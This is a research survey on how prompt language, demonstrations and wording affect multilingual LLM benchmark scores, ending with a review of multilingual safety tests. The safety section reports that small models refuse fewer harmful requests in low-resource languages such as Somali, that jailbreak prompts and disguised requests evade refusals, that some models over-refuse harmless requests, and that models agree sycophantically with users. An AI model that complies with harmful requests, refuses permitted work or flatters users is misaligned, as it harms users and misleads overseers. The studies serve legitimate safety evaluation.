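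Letting a model reason first also helped when the prompt was only a short question. Switching to the test language lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 6.0 points in its ordinary mode and 2.5 points in its "thinking" mode.

For another 8,000 pairs, the post and the claim were in different languages, so the instruction had no single test language to match. With the short question alone, scores fell by an average of 3.9 points when the instruction was in the post's language and 1.5 points when it was in the claim's language.

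### Translating one part at a time

The language of the instruction may matter less than the language of the text the model works on. In *Beyond English*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) divided prompts into an instruction, a context (the passage or sentences), demonstrations and an output. Each part could be in English or the original language, which gives 8 zero-shot and 16 few-shot combinations. They covered 35 languages and four tasks, translating with Google Translate. The models they tested, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are now well out of date.

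For GPT-3.5, the researchers calculated how strongly the language of each part of the prompt correlated with the score. In question answering, the correlations for the instruction ranged from 0.04 in favour of the original language to 0.14 in favour of English. For the context, they ranged from 0.12 to 0.48, always in favour of the original language. A user of that model would have gained more by leaving the context untranslated than by changing the language of the instruction.

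Mondshine and colleagues describe the preference for English instructions as slight. That fits three of their tasks, but in summarisation the correlations in favour of English ranged from 0.30 to 0.42 for Azerbaijani, Nepali, Persian and Uzbek. The other instructions were machine-translated, so poor translation may explain part of this preference.

They also report that translating only some parts of the prompt beat both an all-English prompt and an untranslated one in about 90% of languages. This result overstates the benefit, because they picked the best combination for each language after seeing the scores. With 250 examples per language, the best of 24 equally good setups would look better than a typical one just by luck. But luck can't explain the largest gains. In Telugu question answering, for example, the best combination scored about three times as high as the untranslated prompt.

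More recent evidence also supports keeping the original text when a question depends on local knowledge. In *CulturALL* (2026), a test of culturally specific tasks in 14 languages, accuracy was 44.5% on the original questions and 36.4% on their English translations.

### Are stronger models less sensitive?

*Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) kept the texts fixed and varied only the language of the prompt. Six models classified Russian and Ukrainian Telegram posts by whether they mentioned human rights violations, and English news reports by whether they described attacks on human rights defenders. Professional translators put the prompts into languages that included Chinese, Lingala and Burmese, and native speakers checked the translations.

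| Model | Mean F1 over prompt languages | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.800 | 0.011 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.776 | 0.016 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.773 | 0.028 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.687 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.663 | 0.055 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.564 | 0.147 |

Nemkova and colleagues conclude that alignment, not size, makes a model stable, but their experiment can't separate the two. The unstable models have only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B had also been trained to follow instructions.

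The prompts were also few-shot, and the published English prompt includes the examples, so translating it probably changed the language of both the examples and the instruction. The results therefore do not isolate the effect of the instruction's language, but they do show that examples do not guarantee stability in weak models.

A model can also get similar F1 scores across prompt languages while making different decisions. DeepSeek-V3's mean score varied little, but its decisions under every other prompt language differed significantly from those under English.

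Other recent comparisons differ on which prompt language works best. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) reports almost identical average accuracy with English prompts (50.3%) and prompts in the language of the task (51.0%). In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), models that graded other models' answers in Spanish and Basque did consistently better with English grading instructions than with translated ones.

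Translation can also improve an instruction. *Imperative Interference* (2026) measured how well four models followed instructions in English, Mandarin, French and Spanish. One Mandarin translation put the word "prefer" in bold, which cleared up an ambiguity in the English, and Anthropic's Haiku went from following the instruction half the time to every time. Haiku always followed another instruction in English and never in Mandarin, while Gemini did the reverse.

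A translated instruction does not necessarily make a model work in the test language, either. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), models scored countries on their political history. When the prompt was translated, the models often still wrote their reasoning in English, and their scores barely changed, perhaps because they were drawing on the same knowledge.

### The wording within one language

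An instruction can be phrased in many ways within one language, and in an older study the wording could affect scores more than the language gap being measured. Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation*, tested how well BLOOMZ 7B handles dialects and related languages. When they were choosing zero-shot templates, the best and worst wordings differed by up to 15 points on XNLI and 20 on XStoryCloze, in which the model picks the right ending for a story. With the templates they chose, English led Hindi by 9 points on XNLI and 14 on XStoryCloze.

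Bafna and colleagues kept their instructions in English, partly because BLOOMZ was trained to follow instructions in English and partly to avoid adding translation quality as a variable.

Newer models are still sensitive to prompt wording. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) asked 15 models whether medical texts in English, Chinese or Japanese contained an error. Seven leaned towards "yes" under a neutral prompt and "no" under a cautious one on at least one dataset.

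When comparing languages, the most important question is whether a change of wording affects them all equally. If it does, the gap between them stays the same. A result in *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (2026) suggests that it may not. The system tested matches speech recordings to English descriptions such as "This audio contains abusive speech". Across four phrasings, scores varied by 7 to 8 points in Bhojpuri and Bengali but by 17 to 19 in Malayalam, Punjabi and Tamil. This result is only suggestive because the system is an audio classifier, not a language model. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) notes that a recent study of 13 models that grade answers measured sensitivity to wording only in English.

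### What stays in the prompt

Zero-shot prompting completely removes some problems. The model has no examples whose language or opinions it could copy, and the tester doesn't have to choose examples or average over several random draws. But the instruction's language and wording, the output format and the label words can still affect the results. Correct answers can lose marks because of their format, as the scoring errors in English arithmetic showed.

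Label words can lower scores even more. Bafna and colleagues found that using "No" as the Spanish label for a contradiction made BLOOMZ choose that label every time, possibly because "No" is also an English word. Its score fell to about 33%, no better than guessing.

Enomoto and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in their third task, which was to judge whether a product review was positive or negative. These are Suzume's zero-shot scores with the same English instruction and two sets of labels:

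| Reviews | Labels "good" and "bad" | Labels in the language of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 90.5 | 87.9 (*bueno*, *malo*) |
| German | 90.1 | 33.4 (*gut*, *schlecht*) |

A model that gives every review the same label scores 33.3 here. German was 0.4 points behind Spanish with English labels and 54.5 points behind with local labels. A German instruction raised the German score to only 50.6. Keeping the English instruction and adding four demonstrations raised it to only 38.2, so adding examples did not solve the problem in this case either.

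## Which setup is closer to everyday use?

OpenAI prefers zero-shot prompts in *simple-evals*, its set of programs for running benchmarks such as MGSM. It writes that few-shot prompts are carried over from testing base models and older models that were worse at following instructions. It believes that a simple instruction with no examples, followed by a chain of thought, better reflects how models perform in realistic use, but it gives no usage data to support this.

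The limited data suggest that OpenAI is probably right about the first message a person types into a chatbot. But a large share of chat messages come later in a conversation, and some people use a model through an application whose developer has already written a longer prompt, sometimes with examples.

OpenAI did not always follow its own preference for zero-shot prompts. Its results table lists DROP, a reading test, as "3-shot". The same table compares OpenAI's MGSM scores with those of other companies' models, but lists the prompts for those models as "unknown". GPT-4o's November 2024 version scored 90.3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91.6, and a reader can't tell whether the 1.3-point difference comes from the models or from the prompts each company used.

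### What people type

Public chat logs are large enough to measure how often people supply worked examples, but researchers have mostly measured other things. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) released a million ChatGPT conversations in *WildChat*, which they collected by offering free access to people who agreed to share their transcripts. For *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) took 211,414 opening requests from that collection and sorted every word into four categories: the request itself, its context, a role for the model, and the remaining wording. Worked examples have no separate category and would probably count as context. Regular users moved from bare requests towards requests with more context, but that context could be either a pasted article or an example.

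A study by OpenAI covered more than 1.5 million ChatGPT messages, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI*. FlowingData's *what people use chatgpt for* (2025) summarizes the study's breakdown of messages by purpose as 49% "Asking", 40% "Doing" (such as requests for a draft, a plan or code) and 11% "Expressing". A message in any of these categories could include a worked example.

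Šekrst and Karlić (2026) address this question most directly in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, a study of 2,000 English prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. They write that few-shot examples are a habit of technical users and do not appear in the speech of people who simply ask for what they want. This is plausible, but it is an impression. They annotated how direct and polite each prompt was and whether it named the action the user wanted, but not whether it contained examples.

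Those annotations do show a change that matters for zero-shot testing. The share of prompts without a stated action, which the model had to infer, rose by 14.9 percentage points between 2023 and 2025. For example, a user might paste in song lyrics and expect a translation without asking for one.

Zero-shot benchmark prompts have no examples, like most everyday messages to a chatbot, but they rarely resemble those messages in other ways. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert reproduces the zero-shot multiple-choice prompt for Tülu 3, an open model he helped train. The prompt includes an instruction to reason concisely and gives, both before and after the question, the exact phrase that must end the answer. Few people ask a chatbot to reason step by step, though this difference matters less now that reasoning models do so without being asked.

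No one appears to have published a count of worked examples in chat logs, either overall or by language. Such a count could be made from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of a million conversations, since both include many languages.

### What developers write

Examples are more common in software prompts. Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, examined 2,163 prompt templates from open-source applications, including tools from Uber and Microsoft, and found examples in 19.9%. They defined an example as one showing what the response should look like, so some are sample outputs with no matching input. All the templates were in English. They date from January 2024 or earlier, when models were worse at following instructions, so the share may have fallen since.

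In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) gathered about 57,500 prompts from code on GitHub and labelled the techniques in each. This collection is larger and newer, but harder to compare. Sample outputs made up 3.34% of all the techniques recorded, and input-answer examples were a separate category. The 3.34% does not contradict the 19.9%, because it is a share of techniques rather than prompts, and a prompt that gives the model a role, asks for structured output and shows a sample adds three to the total.

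These prompts are mostly in English, which accounted for 84.66% of the text whose language Basmov and colleagues could identify. Only 8.19% of prompts contained no English. *PromptSet* (Pister, Paul and colleagues, 2024) had found 84.1% English in a similar collection from January 2024, so the share had barely changed.

Developers may still use an English prompt to process text in other languages. The prompts in the newer collection are written in 62 languages but mention 151 languages and dialects besides English. One contains the instruction "Don't translate the text to English. Keep it in Indonesian." Poelman and de Lhoneux call this mixture of an English instruction and foreign text unnatural, and it may be unnatural as language, but it does occur in working software.

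Basmov and colleagues don't report how often prompts in each language include examples, but readers could count them using the public interface, which can filter prompts by both language and technique. The count wouldn't show how often each template is used, which may range from never in an abandoned project to a million times a day in a popular product. Both collections also leave out closed-source products, which probably include most of the applications that people use.

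### Three kinds of use

The nearest test setup depends on what the model has in front of it when the question arrives.

Suppose someone in Mombasa opens a chatbot and types only the problem about Juma's books, in Swahili. Zero-shot prompting is the closest match, provided that any instruction is also in Swahili. An English instruction makes the match poorer, and the comparisons of instruction languages showed that this difference alone can move a score by ten points.

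In an application with a hidden prompt, a developer writes the prompt once, and every user's message goes into it. Users may never see the prompt and may write very little. *EduWild* (2026) describes chatbots that teachers configured for their own courses. The users, mostly students, wrote a median of nine words per message. If the hidden prompt has English instructions and English examples and the student writes in Swahili, the closest test is few-shot prompting with English demonstrations, which *MEGA* called "zero-shot cross-lingual". This setup reproduces what happens when people elsewhere use a product built in English. After one example in another language, Command R's rate of answering in the right language dropped from 98.6% to 68.3%. Such a product could have the same sort of fault, and a zero-shot test would miss it.

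Most messages in the logs come partway through a conversation. In WildChat's multi-turn conversations, opening requests made up 27% of user messages, according to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). Each conversation has one opening request, so these conversations averaged about 3.7 user messages. In Šekrst and Karlić's sample of English prompts, 54% of those from 2023 and 58% of those from 2025 continued an existing conversation.

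By the user's fourth message, the model has seen three questions and three answers, which resembles few-shot prompting. If they were in Swahili, they also show which language to answer in. But a tester picks correct demonstrations from the same task, while in a conversation the answers are the model's own and the next request may be about something else. In those multi-turn conversations, 40% of user messages were new requests and 27% were requests to try again, with feedback on what the model had got wrong. The requests to try again follow answers the user did not want, which are poor examples to imitate. Of the standard setups, in-language demonstrations are the closest to everyday use, but a test that used real earlier turns, including mistakes, would be closer. Such turns may affect a model's safety behaviour as well as its accuracy.

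Agents are even further from either setup. An agent works inside a harness, a program that supplies instructions and tools and decides what the model sees at each step. Lambert cites one environment in the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with a hand-built one. This case is extreme, but it shows that a bare question may reveal little about a model that people use as an agent. Basmov and colleagues left agent prompts out of their collection because those prompts differ so much in structure.

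A single score for everyday use would have to combine these cases. Let $w_r(L)$ be the share of use in language $L$ that happens under prompting regime $r$, and $s_r(L)$ the model's score there. The everyday score is then

$$E(L) = \sum_r w_r(L)\, s_r(L)$$

The share of use that is zero-shot can differ between languages, and this affects the gap between their everyday scores. In an invented example, a model scores 90 in English zero-shot and 92 with demonstrations, and 70 and 84 in Swahili. If 80% of use in both languages is zero-shot, the everyday scores are 90.4 and 72.8, a gap of 17.6 points. If Swahili speakers instead do half of their work through applications that include demonstrations, their score rises to 77 and the gap falls to 13.4, with no change in the model. These shares are unknown without usage counts by language, so a claim that one setup gives the realistic language gap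 relies on a guess about them.

### Real questions and benchmark questions

Removing the examples from a prompt does not make its question realistic. *Is Translation All You Need?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of prompting on six benchmarks and on requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. It showed that advice drawn from zero-shot benchmarks can fail on real requests. Every prompt was zero-shot, so the study cannot show whether examples help with those requests.

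The main models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B Chat, both long out of date. These are their average scores on the benchmarks, which covered 24 languages other than English:

| Zero-shot prompt | GPT-3.5: high-, low-resource | Llama 2: high-, low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Question and instruction in the original language | 50.8, 40.8 | 42.5, 29.5 |
| Original question, English instruction | 56.4, 46.0 | 47.3, 35.2 |
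| Original question, reasoning in English | 59.6, 49.6 | 51.3, 36.5 |
| Question translated into English by Google | 61.4, 59.0 | 56.4, 54.4 |

Translation ranks first in every column, and the prompt most like an ordinary message, written entirely in the user's language, ranks last. Part of the difference comes from reasoning, because the translated questions included a request to work step by step and the prompts in the first row did not.

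For the second part, Liu and colleagues took up to 100 requests in each of ten languages from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. Each model answered the original request and an English translation of it, and Google Translate translated the second answer back into the user's language. GPT-4o scored both answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each version scored higher. The remaining cases were ties.

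| Language | GPT-3.5: original, translated | Llama 2: original, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 39, 34 | 24, 49 |
| Chinese | 45, 25 | 20, 50 |
| Spanish | 37, 24 | 24, 42 |
| French | 27, 27 | 23, 40 |
| Vietnamese | 17, 41 | 9, 66 |
| Indonesian | 33, 27 | 14, 57 |
| Korean | 28, 38 | 25, 46 |
| Romanian | 30, 21 | 25, 55 |
| Ukrainian | 24, 40 | 13, 48 |
| Norwegian | 34, 21 | 8, 55 |

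For Llama 2, the results on real requests match those on the benchmarks, and translation does better in all ten languages. For GPT-3.5, the results don't match. The original request did better in six languages, worse in three, and equally well in French. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest are in Chinese and Vietnamese, where one favors the original request and the other favors translation.

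Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 does better with untranslated requests in high-resource languages. The results for Japanese, Chinese and Spanish fit that conclusion, but they also class Vietnamese as high-resource, and translation did better there by 24 points. The results for Romanian and Norwegian, with only 53 requests each, lean towards the originals. The amount of text available in a language does not explain the pattern well.

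The kind of task may explain more. Most of the six benchmarks began as English questions, so translating them into English roughly restores the original wording. People's own requests have no English original, and GPT-4o classified between 30% and 74% of them, depending on the language, as needing local cultural knowledge. The translated answers had also gone through machine translation twice, which does no harm when the answer is a number but can spoil a letter or a poem.

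The XL-Sum benchmark supports this explanation. Its task is to summarize news articles that were not translated from English, and its results resemble those for the real requests. In high-resource languages, GPT-3.5's score fell from 32.5 with everything in the original language to 30.6 with translation, while Llama 2's rose from 30.1 to 33.1. So a benchmark can come closer to everyday use if people write its questions in the test language, whatever the number of demonstrations.

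The study uses a Swahili school exam question to show what translation can destroy. The question asks the student to complete a proverb, and in English its four answer choices become "the outer eye", "long dragon", "sedation" and "smallpox".

### What developers report

Developers have largely moved to zero-shot testing, whatever people do in everyday use. When Lambert and his colleagues trained Tülu 3 in the summer of 2024, they still used a mix of zero-shot and few-shot prompts. He says that everyone was using zero-shot prompts by early 2025, and that few-shot prompts are now very rare for instruction-trained models. He gives no count, so this is a practitioner's account of his field. It fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that demonstrations rarely helped stronger models with English arithmetic once answers were scored correctly.

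Multilingual research has moved less toward zero-shot prompting. *Best-of-L* and the AI Language Proficiency Monitor, both from 2025, included demonstrations in their prompts, as did Philippy and colleagues and Kirtane and Huang in 2026. A company's announcement and a research paper may therefore report Swahili scores from different prompting setups, even on the same benchmark.

The label "zero-shot" also doesn't specify the prompt's format or the settings used to generate answers, and both matter. Lambert notes that companies tune their own prompts for important benchmarks and often do not publish the format. In the model cards for its Qwen reasoning models, Alibaba warns users against always taking the most probable next piece of text, as many testers do. Lambert advises readers to treat a gap of about one point between scores announced by two companies as noise. The same caution applies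 to a gap between languages when the prompts behind the two scores are not public.

### Reasons to test with examples anyway

A test can be useful without matching everyday use. A company that will put examples in its own prompt needs the few-shot score, even if that score overstates how well the model would answer a person typing questions into a chatbot.

Nor can a tester assume that examples always bring out the best in a model. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) compares zero-shot scores with five few-shot conditions, and two models of similar size respond in opposite ways:

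| Model | Zero-shot | Range over five few-shot conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 93.6 | 62.6 to 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 71.8 | 87.0 to 93.1 |

Llama leads by 21.8 points without examples, while Qwen leads in all five conditions with them. Testing with only one setup would have made one of these models look much weaker than it can be. Someone who wants to know what a model can do in a language therefore has to try both setups, and should use separate questions to choose between them.

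Base models allow less choice of setup. Lambert explains that the standard tests for them included between three and eight or more examples. This matters most for languages that the big companies serve badly, where a local team may start from a base model and train it further. Such a team needs to know which model to build on, so it doesn't matter to them which setup is closer to everyday use. Zero-shot scores can lead them to choose the wrong model, as AfriqueQwen-14B's results in Swahili showed.

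## What do zero-shot safety tests find across languages?

Small open models refuse far fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages such as Somali than in English. But in the languages they handle worst, much of what they write instead of refusing is unusable. Some models' main fault outside English is refusing harmless requests. Anthropic reports much better results for its current models, but it averages them over only seven languages.

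Most of these tests are single-turn. The model gets one request with no demonstrations or earlier conversation, much like a user's first message to a chatbot. Testers measure the share of harmful requests the model refuses, $R_{\text{harm}}$, which should be high, and the share of harmless requests it refuses, $R_{\text{safe}}$ (the over-refusal rate), which should be low. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts, needs a different kind of test.

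### Refusal in 23 languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave three chat models from 2024 the same kind of test in 23 languages. The test used 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language, and GPT-4o mini classified each reply as a refusal or not. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The low-resource languages, each with a share below 0.1%, were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

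| Model | Harmful requests refused, 10 high-resource languages | Harmful requests refused, 6 low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% |

The seven languages in between, such as Arabic, Korean and Hindi, averaged 78.9%. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they still treated harmful and harmless requests differently. People who checked 600 of the grader's decisions agreed with 92.5% of them. The grader mislabeled other responses as refusals more often than it missed real refusals, so the true refusal rates may be a little lower.

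Aziz and colleagues say these models often answer harmful requests in low-resource languages. A refusal rate can't establish that, because it doesn't record what the model wrote when it did not refuse.

### What the model writes instead

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) gave four models 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Somali. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each reply as refused, complied or unclear (incoherent, off-topic or in an unrelated language). The requests were zero-shot, but each followed an English system prompt (a developer's standing instruction, placed before the user's message) telling the model to be helpful, harmless and honest.

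| Model | English: refused, complied, unclear | Somali: refused, complied, unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100, 0, 0 | 60, 10, 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96, 4, 0 | 25, 4, 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100, 0, 0 | 7, 12, 81 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83, 17, 0 | 5, 4, 91 |

Refusals fell by 40 to 93 points, but compliance rose much less. Aya's refusal rate dropped by 78 points, yet it complied with fewer harmful requests in Somali than in English. Counting every non-refusal as compliance would have wrongly shown more compliance in Somali.

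Llama and Gemma complied more often in Somali. Dahir, a native speaker, read all 30 Somali replies labelled as compliance and found only nine coherent passages mainly in Somali. All nine came from Gemma, which also had the highest Somali refusal rate. The other models' Somali was too weak for them to give much usable harmful help, and that protection could disappear as their Somali improves.

A control test with 50 harmless Somali requests supports this reading. Dahir judged 32% of Gemma's replies helpful, compared with 2% for Llama and Aya and none for Qwen. Aya also refused 34% of these harmless requests. Llama, Aya and Qwen could hardly answer anything in Somali, so their Somali refusal rates on their own are weak evidence about safety training.

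Dahir also checked a sample of the grader's labels and agreed with all 74 that could be compared. The check was easy because Dahir could see the grader's label and most replies were either stock refusals or obvious nonsense. The English system prompt may have encouraged refusals more strongly when the request was also in English, and Dahir proposes repeating the test with a Somali system prompt and with none.

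### Harmfulness inside the model

A model might fail to refuse a Swahili request because nothing in its internal state marks the request as harmful. Or the information might be there without leading to a refusal. Aziz and colleagues tried to tell these apart with a method similar to Kirtane and Huang's language vectors:

1. They ran harmful and harmless requests in high-resource languages through the model and recorded its hidden state, $h(x)$, at the last token of each request $x$.
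2. They averaged the hidden states of the harmful requests ($\mu_H$) and of the harmless ones ($\mu_N$). The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction $v$.
3. They scored new requests in other languages by how far their hidden states lie along that direction:

$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

The probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one was above 0.85 in most languages. It was well above 0.5, the value expected from guessing, in all of them, including some in which the model seldom refused.

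But requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall. In an invented example, a model refuses any request that scores above 5. In English, harmful requests score about 8 and harmless ones about 2, so the model refuses only the harmful ones. In Swahili, harmful requests score about 4 and harmless ones about 1. The harmful requests still score higher than the harmless ones, but not high enough to trigger a refusal.

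The direction also affects behaviour. Removing it from the hidden states stopped most refusals in high-resource languages, and adding it restored many refusals in low-resource languages, though these needed a larger amount. This is good evidence that missing information does not explain the whole gap. The paper's title makes a stronger claim, but some harmful requests still got no refusal after the researchers added the direction. They accept that a model may need further training where the scores separate the requests poorly.

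Aziz and colleagues then built a correction that adds the direction when a request looks harmful and removes it when a request looks harmless. They set it up with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. They call this method "few-shot", but the examples never appear in the prompt. With the correction, the average difference between $R_{\text{harm}}$ and $R_{\text{safe}}$ rose from about 34 points in the unmodified models to 54.5.

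### Refusing harmless requests

In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, published in October 2026, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in English and 11 other languages. Each request was a single user message with no system prompt. Gemma 3 12B graded the replies, with the English version of the request for reference. They found that low refusal was not the main problem for Qwen2.5 7B.

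XSTest measures how often models refuse safe requests and how often they fail to refuse unsafe ones. It contains 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that superficially resemble them. Qwen refused 6.4% of the safe requests in English and between 13.0% (Chinese) and 23.7% (Bengali) in the other languages, while its refusal rate for unsafe requests stayed largely stable. Llama refused 97.5% of unsafe requests in English but 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. Its refusal rate for safe requests did not change significantly in any language.

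A single safety score would hide this difference. One simple way to pool the results is to average the share of unsafe requests refused and the share of safe requests answered:

$$P = \frac{R_{\text{harm}} + (100 - R_{\text{safe}})}{2}$$

| Model and language | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Pooled score $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, English | 81.5 | 6.4 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Hindi | 83.9 | 19.8 | 82.1 |
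| Qwen2.5 7B, Turkish | 75.1 | 20.6 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Turkish | 69.5 | 10.7 | 79.4 |

In Turkish, the two models' pooled scores are only 2.1 points apart, but Qwen refuses almost twice as many safe requests as Llama, and Llama complies with more unsafe ones, so their developers would need to fix different problems. Testing only unsafe requests would be no better. Qwen would look slightly safer in Hindi than in English, and the results would not show that its over-refusal rate is three times as high in Hindi.

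Qwen's refusal of unsafe requests was stable in the 11 languages in this test, but Aziz and colleagues found that the same model refused just 28.8% of harmful requests in six low-resource languages that the test did not include.

Refusal rates also depend on the kind of request. Al Sahili and colleagues included 90 harmful requests written to disguise their purpose. Both models refused these more often in Bengali than in English (56.7% versus 28.9% for Llama, and 60.0% versus 18.9% for Qwen). Translation may have made the disguise less effective, though the researchers did not test this.

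Translation could also have affected the XSTest results. A safe request can look dangerous because of one ambiguous word, such as "kill" in a programmer's question about how to kill a process on a computer. A literal translation may lose the harmless sense and produce a request that is reasonable to refuse. Of the requests Gemma classified as harmful in English across all the safety datasets, it classified 6.7% as harmless after translation. This figure is rough at best, because Gemma's classifications differed from the datasets' own labels for 11.3% of the English requests.

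### Human and model graders

The main refusal rates in all three studies come from a language model's judgement of the replies. Vij, Chua and colleagues compared such a model's judgements with people's in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (January 2026). Their joint exercise involved AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK.

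The tests covered Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to make a model ignore its rules). The models received each prompt as one block of text, even when the original test had a separate system prompt. The results come from one run per language, and some languages had only part of the set.

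The main measure was the acceptability rate, the share of replies that were relevant and did not enable harm. This differs from a refusal rate because safe, useful answers also count as acceptable. One model averaged 85.1% and the other 73.7% by human judgement. Vij and colleagues do not say which model got which score.

Models generally scored slightly lower in other languages than in English, and all languages stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. The amount of text available in a language did not fully explain the differences, since scores were also lower in Japanese and Mandarin, which have plenty of text. Models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave an acceptable reply to only about half of them.

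On privacy, both models scored lower in English than in some other languages. The gap between English and the highest-scoring language was about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. Choosing the highest scorer for the comparison exaggerates the difference.

The judge model and the human graders disagreed much more in some languages than in others:

| Language | Replies on which the judge model and people disagreed |
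|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| The other four languages | 5% or less each |

Most often, the reply opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge model accepted it. Such errors make a model look safer than it is. If every disagreement were of this sort, automatic grading would raise the Japanese score by 18.9 points and the English score by at most 5, enough to erase or even reverse a real gap between the two languages.

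The judge model's mistakes explain only some of the disagreements. Each institute graded between one and three languages, usually with few people and little cross-checking, so the Japanese graders may have been stricter than the English ones. Local law also affected what counted as harmful. For example, Canada's institute graded the Cantonese replies with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind, and one prompt meant to test copyright violation involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

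Refusals can be hard to recognise. Vij and colleagues found that the models avoided direct rejections in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a blunt "no" would seem impolite. In Cantonese, a model sometimes offered a legal alternative without explicitly refusing. A grader that looks for phrases like "I can't help with that" would undercount refusals in these languages.

Graders seem to agree more often on whether a reply is a refusal than on whether it is harmful. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), two judge models labelled the same pilot replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges agreed on refusal 97.9% of the time, but one rated 6.4% of the replies as unsafe help and the other rated 17.4% that way. Rates of harmful help are therefore not comparable between studies that use different judge models.

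### Requests in two languages

A safety prompt can also mix languages within a sentence. Zhou and colleagues split each of 190 harmful requests into two parts and kept the surrounding words in English. They put one part or the other in Chinese or Spanish and compared refusals between the two versions. The prompts contained no demonstrations, and the system prompt was a short English instruction to be helpful and answer directly.

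The tests covered Gemini 2.5 Flash, a DeepSeek chat model, GPT-5.4 mini and Mistral Small 4, with Claude Haiku 5.5 as the main judge model. The choice of part changed the refusal rate by −0.5 to 13.7 points, depending on the model and language. Only the largest difference, for Mistral Small 4 in Spanish, was still significant after correcting for the number of comparisons across all four models. GPT-5.4 mini refused at least 97.4% of requests in every version.

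The parts differed in length, so the amount of foreign text changed along with its position. A tester who reports only that a prompt was "in English and Spanish" leaves out which parts were in which language, and that can affect the result for a model such as Mistral Small 4.

### Fixed answers instead of free text

Dahir's Somali results show how hard free text can be to grade when a model writes a language badly. Shah, Singh and colleagues avoided this problem in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) by not asking the models to write anything. They used no judge model and tested six models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages, on 33 topics ranging from entertainment to illegal activities.

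For each prompt $x$, which expressed an opinion or asked for agreement, the researchers wrote two answers in advance. One agreed with the user, and the other declined or disagreed neutrally. They then calculated how probable the model found each answer, using the average log-probability of its $N$ tokens:

$$S(y) = \frac{\log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{N}$$

Here $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the whole answer $y$ given the prompt $x$, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Dividing by $N$ keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens. If the agreeing answer had the higher $S$, the prompt counted as a case of sycophancy.

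The table shows the percentage of such cases. Shah and colleagues use "zero-shot" in yet another sense, to label their last group of languages. The five languages in this group, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, are almost absent from the data used to train models to follow instructions.

| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 least-covered languages |
|---|---|---|---|
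| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

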